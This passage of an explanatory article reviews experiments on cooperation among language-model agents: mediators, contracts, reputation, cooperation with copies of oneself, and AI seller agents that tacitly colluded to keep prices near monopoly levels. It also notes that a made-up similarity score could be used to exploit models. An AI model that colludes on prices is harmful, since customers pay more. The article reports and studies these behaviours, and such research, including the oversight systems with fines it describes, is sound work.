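GPT-4o was the most cooperative model without a mechanism but the least successful with each of these three. Under mediation, it scored 0.24, against 0.87 for Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning. It often failed to delegate, even when it had worked out that delegating was the dominant action. The models could submit probabilities instead of a definite choice, and GPT-4o sometimes randomised to "stay unpredictable". Randomising is useful in rock-paper-scissors, but here it only loses points. A selfish player should delegate, so selfishness doesn't explain GPT-4o's low score.

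So once cooperation was an equilibrium, more capable models tended to reach it more often. The evidence covers only six models, and the gap is widest for a single model from 2024. The scores also measure earnings rather than rates of cooperation. Under contracts, a model can score above 1 because other players pay it, and Claude scored low partly because it was too generous to the others. Mediation gives a clearer comparison, because a player who refuses to delegate to a sound mediator can't exploit those who do.

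Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemini's score under mediation (0.87 with it and 0.85 without), and Gemini did slightly better without it under the other two mechanisms. The version without reasoning gave its decisions with no explanation. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models, so the habits of reasoning persist even when a model writes none out. The problem may also be easy, since choosing between delegating and defecting only requires comparing two rows in a table. In either case, the result is evidence for the value of general capability rather than reasoning effort.

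The models also had to design the mediators and contracts, and most of their designs were good. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made delegating an equilibrium. A group needs only one good proposal, provided its members can agree on it. Tewolde and colleagues added the vote because players facing several similar proposals at once would have had a severe coordination problem. They also guaranteed that mediators would follow their plans and that players would pay what they owed. Agents outside a laboratory would have to arrange these guarantees themselves.

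### When a longer record makes things worse

The poor results for reputation are surprising, because the theorem covers the detailed version of reputation and the required strategy is simple. One problem was that models other than Gemini free-rode or undercut between 50% and 100% of the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, before anyone had a record. Players also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. The detailed version did worse than the simple one, even though in theory players need the extra detail to tell punishment from exploitation.

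Under reputation, agents also cooperated more when the records were shorter. *The Memory Curse*, by Liu and colleagues, reports the same tendency in repeated games with a fixed partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21% when it could see 80.

In theory, a longer record should help cooperation, because a player who remembers a defection for longer can punish it for longer. But a longer record is also more likely to contain a defection. If two players each defect by mistake once in a hundred rounds, a record of two rounds has a 96% chance of containing no defections, while a record of 80 rounds has only a 20% chance. With the longer record, a player who treats any past defection as a reason to defect will usually find one.

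Liu and colleagues also paired agents that could see different numbers of past rounds. In the trust game, a Llama-4-Scout agent that saw 80 rounds cooperated 28 percentage points less than its partner, a copy of the same model that saw only two. Both played the same game, so the difference came from how much of it each could see.

The agents with long records wrote less about trust and mutual benefit, but no more about betrayal and risk. In GPT-OSS-20B, words about trust and mutual benefit became 57% rarer. Some of the stronger models mentioned past defections in up to 90% of their reasoning but kept cooperating, because they also considered what they could gain in later rounds. Here, a longer memory helped only the models that also looked ahead, although it is normally an improvement.

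### Playing against a copy of oneself

Similar players may have a reason to cooperate even in a single round, without a mediator or a contract. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), Douglas Hofstadter argued that two players who reason identically about the same problem must reach the same conclusion, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. Since joint cooperation is better for both, both should cooperate. Hofstadter called this *superrationality*.

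The usual objection is that a player's choice does not cause its copy's choice, so defecting is still the dominant action. Supporters of *causal decision theory* judge an action only by what it causes, so they defect even against a perfect copy. Supporters of *evidential decision theory* judge an action by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it. They cooperate, because a player that learns it has cooperated should expect that its copy has too.

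Philosophers have not settled this dispute. It is mostly a curiosity for people, who never meet exact copies of themselves, but language models often do. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), nine models played a single-round prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar their partner was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%.

Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated, because it treated its partner as a separate decision-maker at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of trials when the score was 80%, and it returned to defecting as the score rose further. GPT-4o's choices were nearly random and changed only slowly with the score.

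In their written reasoning, many models treated the score as the probability $b$ that the partner would make the same choice, and assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. With the payoffs above, cooperating then earns $2b$ points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if $b$ is above one half.

This calculation makes sense only if the score is evidence about the choice in question. Two models may agree on 95% of the questions in a science test and still make different choices in a prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters told the models that the score came from one of ten tests, including two that only compared dice rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised those two as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. Anyone who can invent a similarity score could exploit models like these. A model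 that cooperates with GPT 5.4 mini because of a high score gets 0 points, while GPT 5.4 mini gets 3.

When the experimenters measured similarity from the models' answers to moral dilemmas or a personality test, pairs achieved about 72% of the possible gain. They rank this slightly above mediation, but mediation's 70% is an average over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, repetition, mediation and contracts achieved 77% to 84%. When the experimenters measured similarity from answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, the models agreed so rarely that they nearly always defected.

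More capable models may be more open to Hofstadter's argument. Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 found that more capable models expressed more favourable attitudes towards evidential decision theory. A model's attitude to a theory is weak evidence of how it will play. But if models act on these attitudes, greater capability will make cooperation between copies more common, even in single-round games.

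### When outsiders pay for cooperation

Cooperation raises the players' combined payoff, but it can also affect people who aren't players. Competing sellers, for example, face a prisoner's dilemma because they all earn more if they all charge high prices, but each can gain by undercutting the rest. If they cooperate to keep prices high, their customers pay more. Economists call this cooperation *tacit collusion* when the sellers do it without communicating.

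Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had language models run markets of four sellers for 200 periods. A unit cost 1.00 to make. If each seller made the best response to the others, the price would be 1.33 and each would earn 0.08 per period. A monopolist who owned all four firms would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 from each. If three sellers charged 2.05 and the fourth cut its price to 1.50, the fourth would earn 0.34 and the others' profits would fall to 0.08 each. Lee told the models to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention coordination. The table shows how much of the extra profit from monopoly pricing the sellers captured in the last 50 periods, averaged over 20 runs.

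| Sellers | Share of extra profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Claude and two Gemini | 92% | 2.08 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 nano earned little because its prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. The Claude markets usually settled on a single price close to the monopoly level within 15 periods.

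Claude and Gemini rarely retaliated against sellers who undercut them, although in theory the threat of retaliation is what keeps prices high. After the first 30 periods, they cut their price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. Instead, copies of each model started at the same price, 2.50 for Claude and 3.00 for Gemini in every run. Four copies then lowered their prices and stopped at about the same level, much as copies of a model match in a focal-point game. In mixed markets, DeepSeek profited from how rarely they retaliated and earned the most, while Gemini, which did most to raise the price, earned less than either Claude or DeepSeek.

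Lee used each developer's cheapest model and set reasoning to the minimum, so models don't need much reasoning to keep prices high. More reasoning may still raise prices further. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) reports that GLM-5 with reasoning switched on set higher prices than any other model or group of people in the experiment, though this is a single model. Fish and colleagues provided more direct evidence in an earlier experiment, which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes. Prices rose when they inserted concerns about price wars into the notes that seller models kept for themselves, and fell when they inserted thoughts about undercutting. Thinking about a rival's future response also sustains cooperation in a repeated dilemma.

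This kind of collusion is fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient model sellers settled about 22% above the competitive price, but this fell to 10% when one of them was impatient and 3% in a market with five patient sellers. Collusion also depends on how a firm uses its model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents could keep prices high when they saw their rivals' past prices and set a new price every period. Agents that only occasionally revised a range of prices, based on summaries of their own profits, moved towards the competitive price when they played one another.

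Changing the rules can also make collusion unprofitable. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied markets with two firms and two products, which the firms often divided by each leaving one product to the other. With no rules against it, 50% of runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the firms' instructions had no reliable effect, but a system that monitored the market and imposed fines and suspensions reduced the figure to 5.6%. Such a system deters a selfish firm if the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. For example, if colluding earns 10 extra points a round and the system catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to be at least 40 points.
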